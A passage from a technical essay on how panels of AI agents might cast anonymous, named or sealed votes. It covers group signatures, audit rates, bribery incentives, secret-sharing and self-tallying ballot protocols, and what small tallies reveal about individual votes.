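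An operator could instead publish the named votes after a delay, as the US Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings about five years later. A long delay stops copying and also weakens retaliation, because a company may leave the panel before anyone can punish it. A's threat to oppose B's next request meant an average loss of 11.25 for B, more than the 10 that B could save by voting no. If there is more than one chance in nine that A or B will leave before the votes come out, the expected loss falls below 10 and B can ignore the threat. Delay does little against bribery, though, because the briber can promise to pay on publication day.

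The Chinese system divides the information about who owns which agent between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security verifies the owner's identity and gives the State Information Center only a reference number. The ministry can match that number to a person but doesn't know which agents the person runs. The Center knows only which agents belong to the number. To identify an agent's owner, a legal authority must compel the Center to hand over the number and then compel the ministry to match it to a person. A voting panel could divide its records in the same way, with one office keeping the list that links ballots to random numbers and another keeping the list that links those numbers to agents.

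Only rules keep the two halves apart. He and colleagues concede that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone. A chief executive who commands both offices could likewise identify any voter on a panel. He and colleagues also concede that a cryptographic threshold resists abuse better. Several holders each have a share of the opening key, and nobody can open a vote until enough of them cooperate. The majority-vote audits of Camponês and colleagues work this way.

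Five companies with a joint panel could each hold one share of the decryption key. If three shares were enough to open ballots, A, B and C from the vote-trading example could open them whenever they liked and punish D for opposing them. If four were needed, any two companies could block an audit of their own votes. Requiring an outside auditor as well as three companies would at least stop the trading partners from opening ballots on their own.

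### How a group signature works

Group signatures, which cryptographers have studied since 1991, build the seal into the ballot. Any member can sign for the group, and anyone can check that some member signed, but only a designated opener can find out which one. Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, in *Foundations of Group Signatures*, give a general construction. Agent 2's no vote would go through it as follows:

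1. A manager publishes one public key for the whole group and keeps a secret opening key. Each agent has its own signing key, which the manager certifies.
2. Agent 2 writes the message *m*, "no on request 417", and signs it with its own key. This produces an ordinary signature, *s*, which would identify agent 2 to anyone who saw it.
3. Agent 2 encrypts *s*, its identity and its certificate so that only the opening key can decrypt them. The result is *C*.
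4. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, *π*, that *C* contains a valid signature on *m* by a certified member. The proof doesn't reveal which member.
5. The aggregator checks *π* against the group's public key and counts the vote. Fellow voters can run the same check without learning who voted.
6. If the auditor has to open the vote, it uses the opening key to decrypt *C* and reads agent 2's name.

In symbols, the ballot is

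$$(m,\,C,\,\pi), \qquad C = \mathrm{Enc}_{\text{opener}}(2,\ \mathrm{cert}_2,\ s).$$

Bellare and colleagues set a high standard for such schemes. An attacker who has stolen every member's signing key but not the opening key must be unable to tell which of two members produced a ballot. Colluding members, even with the opening key, must be unable to produce a ballot that opens to nobody or to an innocent member. Their own construction was too inefficient to use, but Libert and Joye, in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, mention several practical schemes. The version in *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) also requires the opener to prove that it has named the right signer, so an auditor could not blame agent 3 for agent 2's vote.

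Voting also requires a way to detect repeat ballots. Ordinary group signatures hide whether two ballots come from the same member, so agent 5 could vote three times and approve the deletion alone. Linkable group signatures show that two signatures share a signer without identifying it. However, according to *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026), opening one signature to identify its signer effectively identifies the signer of all the linked ones. A panel should therefore link ballots only within a single request.

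An auditor may still want to follow one voter across requests. *Fair anonymity for the Tor network* (2014) mentions schemes in which the opener can get a token that links a member's signatures without revealing its identity. With such a token, the auditor could discover that one voter cast 20 of the panel's 36 wrong votes, and then decide whether to identify that voter, agent 5.

*Concept and Construction of Group Signature with self-proof capacity* (2023) describes a variant of group signatures in which signers can prove that they signed and other members can prove that they did not. After a bad deletion, an innocent agent could clear itself without waiting for the auditor. But a bribed agent could also prove to the briber how it had voted, and if four of the five agents prove that a ballot isn't theirs, they identify the fifth as the one who cast it.

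### Who may open a vote, and when

Whoever holds the opening key of an ordinary group signature scheme can identify who cast every ballot. Libert and Joye describe a restriction called message-dependent opening, in which the opener also needs a code from a second authority for each message. In their example, police can find out who used a metro line at the time of a crime but learn nothing about other journeys. On a panel, the second authority could release the codes for one disputed request and keep the votes on other requests anonymous. Releasing only the code for "yes on request 417" would not protect a lone dissenter on a five-agent panel, since naming the four agents that voted yes also identifies the one that voted no.

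Opening votes only after proven damage makes agents too cautious. Bad refusals rarely come to light, so the auditor would open almost only approvals. If a request has a 5% chance of going wrong and the penalty for approving it is then 50, voting yes brings an average penalty of 2.5 and voting no brings none. The auditor can correct this by also opening a random sample of refusals and by judging each vote on what the voter knew at the time.

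Brad Templeton's blog post *Semi-Secret Ballot could be good for impeachment votes* suggests that legislatures attach each voter's name to the ballot in a sealed envelope. If the motion passes, officials open the envelopes publicly, and if it fails, they destroy them. Legislators who join a failed revolt against their party's leader therefore stay anonymous. On the five-company panel, this rule could expose the wrong voter. If A's request passed four to one, A would learn that B had opposed it, which a secret ballot without a published tally would have hidden.

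Voters need to know the rule in advance, because a review can't deter them if they don't expect it. It is less clear whether the auditor should tell them when it opens a particular vote. In the Chinese system, the owner gets no notice, and neither agency knows that the authority has identified someone. Withholding notice protects an investigation, since an attacker who had hijacked agent 4 might otherwise hide the evidence, but it also makes abuse harder to detect.

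*Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices* (Ling, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with a scheme in which the manager decides, when a member joins, whether it will be traceable. Members can't tell from their certificates whether they are traceable, but the manager must later reveal the choice and give evidence they can check. A company could make only a newly updated agent traceable, and all five agents would have to vote as if the auditor might look. But if one of the other four caused the damage, nobody could open its ballot. Ling and colleagues also called their scheme far from practical. A simpler safeguard is to record every time a ballot is opened and tell the agent's owner after the investigation.

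### How often the auditor must look

Let *q* be the probability that the auditor opens a given vote. Suppose a voter's owner would gain *b* from approving a harmful deletion, perhaps as a small bribe for the outcome. If the auditor opens that vote, the owner pays a penalty *L*. An honest no vote carries a risk too. Once the auditor opens it, it may leak, with probability *ℓ*, to the people who wanted a yes, and they would then make the owner lose *r*. Voting honestly is the better choice when

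$$q\,(L-\ell r) > b.$$

If *b* is 1, *L* is 50, *r* is 40 and nothing leaks, any *q* above 2% is enough. *q* must exceed 3.3% if half of all opened votes leak, and 10% if the auditor publishes every vote it opens. If *r* rises to 60 and opened votes are published, no *q* works, and opening more votes only gives the owner more reason to give in. So a small *q* is enough when the penalty is large compared with the temptation and opened votes stay with the auditor, but the fear of exposure returns when powerful companies can learn what the auditor learns.

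Publishing even a few votes also makes the cheap bribe in Dal Bó's model work again. Suppose the auditor publishes all five ballots on 2% of requests. The outsider promises each voter 550 for a decisive yes and 0.50 for any other yes, payable only if the ballots are published. On average these promises are worth 11 and 0.01, as before, so all five vote yes and the outsider expects to pay 0.05 in total. The only added difficulty is that the voters must believe the outsider could pay 1,650 instead of 33.

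A review rate that deters a dishonest owner may be far too low to reveal a weak model. Agent 5 cast about 20 wrong votes on 40 harmful requests, but an auditor who opened 2% of the requests would probably see none of them. This matters most to a company that owns all five agents. Its agents have nothing to lose, so the review rate *q* doesn't deter them and only determines how much the company learns. Such a company may as well let its auditor read every vote, provided the requester and the other agents can't.

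### Objections from both sides

Defenders of anonymity reply that a vote is not secret if someone can find out who cast it. As *Privacy on the Blockchain* (2016) notes, a group signature hides its signer only while the group's master chooses not to reveal the name. The encrypted names also stay in the records, so anyone who steals the decryption key years later can find out who cast every old ballot. And a company that planned to identify voters only after a disaster may gradually start doing so for routine performance reviews.

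He and colleagues accept that such protection is conditional. They suggest asking whom the protected party has most reason to fear. Leaving the names with a public authority makes sense if the threat comes mainly from private businesses. But if the authority is itself the main threat, the design concentrates power in the wrong place, and where no court restrains the authority, they advise "do not deploy escrow here." By the same test, a sealed vote suits a single operator whose agents face outside requesters, but not five competing companies if company A holds the key that opens the votes.

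Advocates of named votes object that delay lets harm spread. If the company reviews votes once a year and receives 200 harmful requests in that time, a panel that includes agent 5 will approve about 5.6 of them, compared with about 1.7 if an agent as good as the other four took its place. Waiting a year therefore lets through about four more harmful actions. The customer whose database has vanished cannot look up the votes either, although on Mill's view the customer has a claim to see them. The system of He and colleagues has a similar drawback, which they acknowledge: an agent's victim can discover its owner only through a legal process.

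An auditor who reads every sealed vote the day it is cast would notice agent 5 about as quickly as readers of a public record would. But only the auditor could notice, so a company with a careless or corrupt auditor would be worse off than one with open records.

### Voting once openly and once in secret

Vermeule (2015), in *Open-Secret Voting*, explores a different compromise, in which the same body votes twice on the same question. The idea comes from Bentham, who recommended following an open vote with a secret one when an assembly seemed to be under hidden influence. His example was a Polish council deciding whether to put an army under independent command. The council rejected the plan 148 to 114 in an open vote, then approved it 140 to 122 in a secret one. Bentham thought Russia had bribed or frightened the members, and called the secret vote an "appeal from the apparent to the real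 wish" of the assembly.

Vermeule finds this reasoning flawed. The gap between the two votes doesn't show which one was honest, and a follower of Mill could say that the open vote made members consider the public while the secret one let them vote for what they themselves wanted. If the secret vote does show what members really want, the open vote is pointless. Members may also posture in the open vote if they know the secret one will prevail.

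Vermeule would keep the procedure as a way to get a second opinion. The hope is that people vote more responsibly in the open and more independently in secret, so both results are informative. This works best when the votes are advisory, because a binding vote needs a rule for what happens when the two results differ.

Holding both a named and a secret vote is easier in some ways with AI agents than with people. People remember how they voted the first time, but an operator can run two fresh copies of each agent, telling one that its name will appear on its vote and the other that it won't. Neither vote can then influence the other, and the second vote mostly just adds computing time. If the results differ, the system can refer the request to a human. The second vote is useful only if agents vote differently when they believe their votes are secret.

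### Where the three views part

The choice between anonymous, named and sealed votes turns on three disputed questions:

- **Can agents cast ballots that nobody can trace, not even the operator?** If they can't, an "anonymous" vote is really a sealed vote that anyone with access to the host's log can open.
- **Do small tallies and logs give the votes away even if the cryptography works?** If fellow voters can work out who voted which way, a sealed vote exposes agents to the same pressure as a named one.
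- **Does secrecy improve decisions?** Defenders of anonymity expect more independent votes, and advocates of names expect more careful ones. If agents vote the same way whether or not others can see their votes, and nobody outside is putting pressure on their owners, the operator might as well record names openly.

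## Can a small group cast ballots that nobody can trace?

Cryptographers have designed secret ballots for small groups since the early 1980s, and several of the later designs would run easily on a panel of five agents. The designs hide votes in one of two ways. Some cut the link between a ballot and its voter, so that people can read the ballots without knowing who cast them. Others leave the voter's name on the ballot but encrypt the vote and reveal only the total. Either way, the voters have to trust somebody, and the designs differ mainly in how many parties would have to conspire to expose agent 2's vote against deleting the database.

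### Collectors, key holders and shuffling servers

With a trusted collector, each agent sends its vote to a single program, which announces the tally. That program can reveal how every agent voted, and the agents have to trust its count. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, explains that an election run as a complete black box keeps ballots secret, but nobody can verify the result.

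Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, removes much of this dependence. The collector adds five encrypted votes into one encrypted tally, anyone can repeat the addition, and a few trustees, each holding part of the key, decrypt only the total. The web-based voting system Helios works this way. The trustees could still decrypt a single ballot if enough of them conspired.

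Voters can also hold the key themselves. *Are Voters Willing to Collectively Secure Elections?* (Li, Sonmezler and colleagues, 2025) describes a blockchain system in which voters may volunteer to hold part of the key, and 30 of its 40 test users did. However, the system decrypts each ballot separately, and each ballot contains an identifier that the election's host gave to the voter. A host who kept a record of which voter received which identifier could trace every vote after the count.

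A mix-net, or chain of shuffling servers, checks the voters' names and then removes them. The first server takes the five encrypted ballots, re-encrypts each one to change how it looks, and passes them on in random order with a zero-knowledge proof that it hasn't changed any vote. The next server does the same. After the last shuffle, the key holders decrypt the ballots. Nobody can tell who cast which ballot as long as at least one server is honest and deletes its ordering, and the key holders don't decrypt the ballots from before the first shuffle. Camponês and colleagues note that once a system has cut the link between voter and ballot, nobody can restore it for an audit. A mix-net therefore suits an anonymous vote but not a sealed one.

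### Splitting each vote into shares

Secret sharing lets agents vote without a collector who sees the votes. Suppose the agents do arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Agent 1 votes yes, which counts as 1, and picks a random slope, say 7. It gives agent *k* the share 1 + 7*k*, so agents 1 to 5 hold 8, 4, 0, 7 and 3. A single share reveals nothing about the vote, because some slope fits it whichever way agent 1 voted. Two shares are enough to work out both the slope and the vote.

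The other agents split their votes the same way. Every agent then adds up the shares it holds and passes on only the sum. The five sums also lie on a line, whose value at zero is the tally.

Camponês and colleagues built a system for human administrators that works on this principle. When someone requests a privileged command, each administrator votes yes or no in a pop-up window. The administrator's computer splits the vote into shares, sends them to the other voters' computers and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the vote is either 0 or 1. Without the proof, one administrator could submit a vote of 5 and outweigh everyone else. The computers agree on which votes arrived in time, multiply each share by the voter's weight, add up the results and send the sums to the program that controls the command. This program computes the tally inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor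 designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and releases only the decision.

The system tolerates dishonest or broken voters as long as they make up less than a third of the group, so a group of five can tolerate one. Rebuilding a vote takes one more share than the number of tolerated faults. Any two voters in a group of five, or any three in a group of nine, could therefore pool their shares and read everybody's vote. This is consistent with the design's claim to withstand only one bad voter in a group of five, but that guarantee is weak for a panel on which two companies might have a common interest.

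The same stored shares make the audit possible. Once a majority of voters, each counted equally, agrees to open an old vote, the computers publish the shares they logged at the time, and the program rebuilds each ballot from them. A voter who refuses to hand over its shares cannot prevent this, because the others have enough. Camponês and colleagues want audits to cover harmful refusals as well as harmful approvals. However, the majority requirement is only a rule in the software, so two dishonest voters out of five could combine their shares and rebuild the ballots without an audit.

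The procedure is fast enough for a panel of agents. In tests with 4 to 61 voters, a vote among four took an average of 0.2 seconds with a message delay of 5 milliseconds, and 2.9 seconds with a delay of 150 milliseconds. With about 60 voters it took 100 seconds. These times assume that every voter answers instantly. Human administrators would take far longer to decide than the computers take to count, and agents that search for a backup before voting probably would too.

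### Anonymous members with one-time tags

*Private Multisig v0.1*, the 2025 plan for a shared wallet, hides the voter's identity with a membership proof. The wallet keeps a public list of its members' keys. A voter proves in zero knowledge that it holds the secret behind one of these keys, without revealing which. It also attaches a tag computed from that secret and the proposal. If the same member votes again on the same proposal, the tag is the same and the wallet rejects the second ballot. Members send their ballots through relayers, so the account that submits a ballot needn't belong to the voter.

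The wallet also encrypts the votes until the end. Each ballot comes with one piece of the decryption key, so the key is complete only when every member has voted. The last voter can therefore work out the earlier votes before choosing its own. Any member can also block a proposal by never voting, even a proposal to expel that member.

Public discussion of the plan showed that such designs are easy to get wrong. Its developer found the first method of deriving keys "critically insecure" and replaced it. A reader then noticed that anyone could calculate a member's secret keys after two votes, because each vote published one equation in the same two unknowns. The wallet now makes members change one of their two keys after every vote, so it can handle only one proposal at a time.

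The formulas appear to contain another leak. Every ballot publicly includes the voter's piece of the decryption key. Anyone can calculate the public value for that piece and compare it with the values expected for each member, which can be calculated from the membership list. With five members, this takes at most 25 combinations of listed keys, and the match identifies the voter. Once the last member has voted, anyone can also use the complete key to decrypt each ballot separately, so the wallet as specified would reveal which member's key cast which vote.

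The reader who spotted the two-equation problem suggested that members keep their key pieces secret and publish only their contributions to decrypting the total. This should also stop the second leak, but it would require another round because members can't help decrypt the total until all the votes are in.

### Ballots whose masks cancel out

A small group gets the strongest protection from protocols in which the voters run the election themselves. In the early ones, a single faulty voter could ruin the election, or the voters had to exchange private messages. *Self-tallying Elections and Perfect Ballot Secrecy* (Kiayias and Yung, 2002) proposed the first self-tallying protocol with perfect ballot secrecy. "Self-tallying" means anyone can compute the tally once the last ballot is in, without help from an authority or the voters. "Perfect ballot secrecy" means nobody can learn more about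 some voters' ballots than the tally reveals unless all the other voters cooperate.

In their protocol, each agent picks five random numbers that add up to zero and assigns one to every agent, including itself. It publishes the numbers in a disguised form that lets anyone check the sum. Each agent then hides its vote under a mask made from the five numbers assigned to it, and the result is its ballot. Because each agent's numbers add up to zero, the five masks do too, so they cancel out when someone combines the ballots. All the masks are random if at least one agent chooses its numbers honestly. The group can also prepare masks for many votes in advance, which would suit a panel that votes every day.

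Groth later simplified the protocol, but in that version the voters have to act one after another. According to *BVOT* (Javani and Sherman, 2020), this takes *n* + 1 rounds of messages for *n* voters, or six for a panel of five. *Anonymous voting by two-round public discussion* (Hao, Ryan and Zieliński, 2010) describes a protocol that takes only two rounds for a group of any size and needs no trusted party or private channels.

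The protocol is simple enough to work by hand for three agents. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and the agents agree to use powers of *g* = 2. These powers repeat every eleven steps because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, so exponents are taken modulo 11.

In the first round, each agent *i* picks a secret number *xᵢ* and publishes the key 2 to the power *xᵢ*. It then multiplies the keys of the agents before it and divides by the keys of the agents after it:

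$$Y_i = \prod_{j<i} g^{x_j} \Big/ \prod_{j>i} g^{x_j} = g^{y_i}.$$

Agent 2, for instance, divides agent 1's key, 8, by agent 3's key, 4, and gets 2. In the second round, each agent raises its *Yᵢ* to the power of its own secret to get its mask. It then publishes its ballot, which is the mask multiplied by 2 for a yes vote or the unchanged mask for a no vote.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
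| Secret *x* | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Published key | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| *Y*, from the other agents' keys | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Masking exponent *y* | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Mask | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Vote | 1 (yes) | 1 (yes) | 0 (no) |
| Ballot | 4 | 18 | 9 |

Anyone can now multiply the ballots. The product 4 × 18 × 9 is 648, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. Since 4 is 2², two agents voted yes.

The masks cancel because their exponents add up to 3·4 + 5·1 + 2·8 = 33, which is 0 modulo 11. This works for any choice of secrets because the product of any two agents' secrets appears once with a plus sign in the later agent's mask and once with a minus sign in the earlier agent's.

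Agents 2 and 3 can expose agent 1's vote if they cooperate. Agent 1's mask is made from two numbers, one shared with agent 2 and the other with agent 3. Agent 2 can calculate the first by raising agent 1's key to the power of its own secret, which gives 8⁵ = 16. Agent 3 can calculate the second in the same way, 8² = 18. Together, they find that agent 1's mask is 1/(16 × 18), or 2. Dividing the ballot, 4, by this mask leaves 2, so agent 1 voted yes.

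Agent 2 alone doesn't have the 18 and would have to calculate it from the published keys 8 and 4. This is easy by trial and error with numbers this small, but infeasible in the enormous mathematical groups that real systems use. On a panel of five, every mask contains four shared numbers, so all four other agents must cooperate to remove it. Those four could always expose the fifth agent's vote by subtracting their own votes from the tally, so no protocol that publishes a tally can protect a vote when all the other agents collude.

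The agents also have to prove that they followed the rules. Each proves in the first round that it knows its secret, and in the second that its vote is 0 or 1. *A Smart Contract for Boardroom Voting with Maximum Voter Privacy* (McCorry, Shahandashti and Hao, 2017) implements the protocol as an Ethereum program that checks these proofs. The program ties each proof to the sender's account. Otherwise, one voter could copy another's key and later its ballot, and so cast the same vote without knowing what it was. A test election with 40 simulated voters cost about $0.73 per voter, and checking a ballot took roughly half a second. Hao, in *How to vote anonymously under ubiquitous surveillance*, thinks a decentralised scheme with the same security is unlikely to be much more efficient.

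Javani and Sherman avoid these proofs. Their voters choose between disguised prime numbers without knowing which prime stands for which option, so a voter who tampers with a ballot can't tell which side will benefit. But their protocol takes five rounds, and they assume that nobody tries to sabotage the vote.

Here is how the methods compare for a panel of five:

| Method | Who could expose agent 2's vote | If one agent never votes |
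|---|---|---|
| Trusted collector | The collector | The count goes ahead |
| Encrypted tally with several key holders | Enough key holders to decrypt | The count goes ahead |
| Shuffling servers | All the servers together, or enough key holders | The count goes ahead |
| Secret sharing with two shares per vote | Any two voters | The count goes ahead |
| Membership proofs, as in the shared wallet | Nobody, if the ballot leaks nothing else | The proposal stalls |
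| Self-tallying protocol | All four other voters together | The tally is unreadable without a repair round |

### Missing voters, lost keys and the last ballot

Suppose agent 3 in the worked example publishes its key and then crashes before voting. The masks on the other two ballots no longer cancel, so the result is meaningless. The product of those ballots is 4 × 18 = 72, which is 3 modulo 23. Since 2⁸ is also 3 modulo 23, the count comes out as eight yes votes from two agents.

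The remaining agents can repair the tally. Agents 1 and 2 publish the numbers they share with agent 3, which are 18 and 12 respectively. Multiplying 3 by both gives 4 again, or two yes votes. Kiayias and Yung include a repair round of this kind, with proofs that the published numbers are correct. But the round needs every remaining voter, so a second crash at that point means starting again.

Even rare crashes can often stall a protocol that needs every agent to answer. If each of five agents independently fails to answer one time in a hundred, a protocol that needs all five will stall on almost 5% of requests, while one that needs only four will stall on 0.1%. The system of Camponês and colleagues can work with four. It also lets an absent administrator's vote pass to a trusted colleague, but on a panel of agents that would give one agent two votes and partly defeat the purpose of having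 five.

No self-tallying protocol can count an incomplete set of ballots while keeping every vote private. Kiayias and Yung explain why. If anyone could count any four of the five ballots, an observer could count all five and then count again without agent 2's. Three yes votes both times would mean that agent 2 voted no. *Time, Privacy, Robustness, Accuracy* (El Orche, Géraud-Stewart and colleagues, 2022) proposes running several smaller elections in parallel so that a few absences don't spoil them all, but this sacrifices a measured amount of privacy and accuracy. It suits a group of five agents poorly, because an error of one vote can reverse the outcome.

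Losing a key can be as bad as losing a voter. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its officers with Helios, as McCorry and colleagues mention. In its 2025 election, three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee permanently lost their part, so the IACR had to announce in November that it couldn't decrypt the result, and hold the election again. It also decided to let any two of the three trustees decrypt the result in future elections. This protects against another lost key, but it also means two trustees can conspire to read the ballots, where before it took all three.

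The last voter is a problem even when nobody is missing. Agent 3 can calculate its mask, 9, and multiply it by the two published ballots before publishing its own. It then knows that the others cast two yes votes and can choose its vote accordingly. On a panel of five, the last agent might find the others split two to two. It would then know that its vote is decisive, and its owner could sell that vote for much more than 0.01.

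McCorry and colleagues prevent this with an extra round, in which every voter publishes a hash of its ballot, a code that commits it to that vote, before anyone publishes a ballot. The last voter can still calculate the tally early but can no longer change its vote. It can still refuse to publish its ballot if it dislikes the result, so the Ethereum program collects a deposit from each voter and keeps it if the voter drops out. This works only if the voter's owner values the deposit more than the outcome.

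In another solution, by Kiayias and Yung, the authority that runs the election takes part as an extra voter and publishes an empty ballot after the deadline. The masks don't cancel until then, so nobody can read the tally, but the voters have to trust the authority not to help the last voter see it before voting.

### Voters who can prove how they voted

All these protections require the voter to keep its secret number private. If agent 1 in the worked example tells a briber that its secret is 3, the briber can check that 2³ matches the published key, 8. The briber can then raise 16 to the power 3 to get the mask, 2, and see that the ballot contains a yes. The briber would detect a lie because no other number below 11 matches the key. McCorry and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their system only for elections with little risk of coercion.

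Secret sharing has the same weakness. In the system of Camponês and colleagues, each voter publishes a commitment, a number that fixes the vote without revealing it. A voter can prove how it voted by disclosing the random value used to make the commitment.

Li and colleagues guard against bribery much as Buterin's MACI does, by letting voters override an earlier ballot until voting closes. But their system decrypts all the ballots in public at the end, so a briber can still check how a voter voted if the voter showed the briber its identifier beforehand.

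### What holds against unlimited computing power

Most of these protocols are secure only as long as certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. Ding, Emery and colleagues warn that large quantum computers could break all earlier anonymous veto networks, the family of protocols that the two-round vote developed from. They propose versions based on a different kind of problem, involving lattices. The danger is greatest when ballots are public, since anyone can save them now and decrypt them years later.

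Brandt and Sandholm (2005), in *Decentralized Voting with Unconditional Privacy*, required that four of five agents working together, even with unlimited computing power, learn nothing about the fifth beyond what the published result implies. They proved that no protocol can meet this requirement and reveal only the outcome of a majority vote.

Four cases are enough to show why:

| | Agent 5 votes yes | Agent 5 votes no |
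|---|---|---|
| Three of the other four vote yes | Approved | Approved |
| Two of the other four vote yes | Approved | Refused |

In the top row, the deletion passes however agent 5 votes. If the protocol reveals only the outcome, the other four must see the same pattern of messages either way, or they would learn agent 5's vote. In the left column, agent 5 must likewise see the same pattern whether two or three of the others vote yes. Each side's messages depend only on its own votes, its random choices and the messages it has received. So if neither change affects the pattern by itself, both together can't affect it either. The messages in the bottom right would then follow the same pattern as in the other three cases, and the protocol would approve a request it should refuse.

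Sums don't have this problem, because one changed vote always changes the total. Each of five agents can split its vote into five random numbers that add up to it, keep one and send one to each of the other four. Each agent then publishes the sum of the numbers it holds. Adding these sums gives the tally, and no amount of computing power reveals more about the votes than the tally does. Every pair of agents needs a private channel, and Brandt and Sandholm assume that all the agents follow the protocol.

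A panel that requires unanimity can also hide how many agents objected. Each agent that objects submits a random number, and the others submit zero. If the total isn't zero, at least one agent objected. Nobody learns anything more from the total, except that an objector can tell whether it was the only one.

Five agents can therefore hide their votes behind a published tally without relying on unproven mathematical assumptions. To hide the tally as well, they have to rely on something else. That could be a trustworthy majority among the agents, as Brandt and Sandholm note, or a problem too hard for the opponent's computers to solve. Camponês and colleagues rely on the processor's protected area. Their analysis shows that without it, repeated tallies can reveal individual votes, especially when every voter has a different weight.

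### When one operator holds every key

Each of these protocols assumes that nobody else can read the secrets stored on a voter's computer, an assumption McCorry and colleagues state explicitly. A human director can usually make sure of this, but an AI agent runs on a machine that belongs to its operator, who may be able to read those secrets.

Kotra's *Conclave* describes a system that comes close to a secret ballot among AI agents. Language models score a piece of work from 0 to 100, and a program encrypts each score and sends it to an Ethereum contract. The contract adds up the encrypted scores, and a network of outside computers decrypts only the average. In Kotra's illustration, the scores are 87, 92 and 64, and only their average, 81, is published. But the set-up file contains the private keys of all three agents, and the contract allows each agent's key to decrypt that agent's score,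 so anyone with the file can read all three. That person could probably read the scores even without the keys, because the program that runs each agent receives the score in plain text before encrypting it.

The two-round protocol is no better if one operator runs all the agents. In the worked example, that operator has the secrets 3, 5 and 2 on its own disk. Exposing agent 1 requires the cooperation of agents 2 and 3, and the operator controls both. It could also cast all the ballots itself, and the proofs would still be valid because they show only that somebody with the right keys voted.

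An operator that wanted to prevent itself from tracing votes could run each agent inside protected hardware that creates the agent's key and never releases it. An outside party could check that the right software was running. The operator would have to give up its record of what the agents wrote while they voted, and it would have to trust the hardware's maker. Even then, it could give a fresh copy of an agent the same request and make a good guess at how the original voted.

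The protocols are much more useful when five companies each run one agent on their own machines. Company A then can't read the vote of B's agent from the ballots unless C, D and E all help, which is far better than trusting whichever company hosts the count. With separate owners, cryptography can therefore make a vote untraceable to everyone except the voter's owner, who can still prove to a briber how its agent voted. A single operator can always trace the votes unless it gives up access to its own agents. If it only wants to hide the votes from the requester and the other agents, it can more simply restrict who may read the log.

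## What does the result reveal when few agents vote?

Suppose five companies each run one agent, and the agents cast untraceable ballots. With so few voters, the announced result may be enough to work out who voted which way. Better cryptography can't prevent this. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2018) explains that a secure joint computation hides everything except what a participant can infer from the public result and its own input. Cryptographers call this inferable information the "acceptable" information flow and mostly ignore it. The only way to reduce it is to publish a different result, such as a less detailed or deliberately inaccurate one.

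### Unanimous and nearly unanimous tallies

If the tally is five to nothing, anyone who sees it knows all five votes. When each of *n* agents votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a unanimous tally is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

"Even odds" in the table means that each agent is as likely to vote yes as no.

| Agents | Unanimous, even odds | Unanimous, each approves 90% | One dissenter, even odds | One dissenter, each approves 90% |
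|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 73% | 75% | 27% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 59% | 31% | 33% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 39% | 3.5% | 39% |

The 90% columns are probably closer to a working panel, since most requests that reach it will be harmless.

A larger panel is unanimous less often, but each unanimous vote exposes more agents. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2025), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, multiply the chance of unanimity by the number of voters to get the expected number whose votes the result reveals. If every agent approves 90% of requests, this number rises from 2.2 on a panel of three to 3.0 on a panel of five and 3.5 on a panel of nine. It eventually falls as panels grow. If each voter backs the favourite with probability 70%, for example, it drops below 0.01 at 22 voters.

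A voting system can leak votes in this way and still pass the usual test of ballot privacy, which Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues (2019) describe in *Risk-Limiting Tallies*. A system passes if an attacker can't distinguish an election from the same election with two voters' choices swapped. If everybody voted yes, swapping two votes changes nothing, so the system passes even though the attacker knows every vote.

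A four-to-one tally reveals every vote only to the agent in the minority. If agent 2 cast the only no, it knows that the other four voted yes. When each agent on a panel of five independently votes yes 90% of the time, about 92% of tallies are either unanimous or have a single dissenter. On a panel of three, every tally is one of these two kinds, so at least one agent always learns all the votes. Even with a three-to-two tally, the two losing agents can work out the other votes if they tell each other how they voted. If the agents belong to competing companies, a requester whose own agent cast the only yes knows that all the other companies' agents voted no and can punish those companies.

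Information theory provides an overall measure. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so five even-odds votes contain five bits. The information in their tally is

$$H = -\sum_{k=0}^{5} P(k)\log_2 P(k) \approx 2.2 \text{ bits}, \qquad P(k)=\binom{5}{k}\Big/32.$$

With five agents, the tally reveals an average of 44% of the information about how each agent voted. The average is 60% for three agents and 29% for nine. The amount revealed varies widely with the result. Among five agents, a five-to-nothing tally reveals every vote, while a three-to-two tally leaves ten equally likely possibilities for who voted which way.

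### When the observer knows how the agents tend to vote

Real agents aren't interchangeable. Suppose agent 1 is cautious and votes no on 60% of requests, while each of the other four votes no on 5%. A request passes four to one. An observer who knew nothing about the agents would give each of them a 20% chance of being the dissenter. An observer who knows their tendencies can compare two explanations:

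$$P(\text{only agent 1 votes no}) = 0.6 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.489$$

$$P(\text{only one of the others votes no}) = 4 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^3 \times 0.4 \approx 0.069$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that agent 1 is the dissenter is the first number divided by the sum of both:

$$\frac{0.489}{0.489+0.069} \approx 0.88.$$

If the system had announced only that the request passed, the observer would have learned almost nothing about agent 1. The other four nearly always provide enough yes votes by themselves, so the probability that agent 1 voted no would have stayed at about 60%.

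A rival company can easily learn tendencies like these by giving the same commercial model a few hundred invented requests and counting its refusals. If the panel publishes written reasons, the writing style may also help identify the dissenter.

Part of the 88% was there before the vote, since the observer already expected agent 1 to refuse. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, account for this by comparing what the observer believed before and after seeing the result. They call the outcome of this comparison plausible deniability, and prove that the deniability a voter loses on average equals the "bribe margin", which is how much more likely the voter is to get paid for a yes than for a no when the briber chooses the best possible condition for payment.

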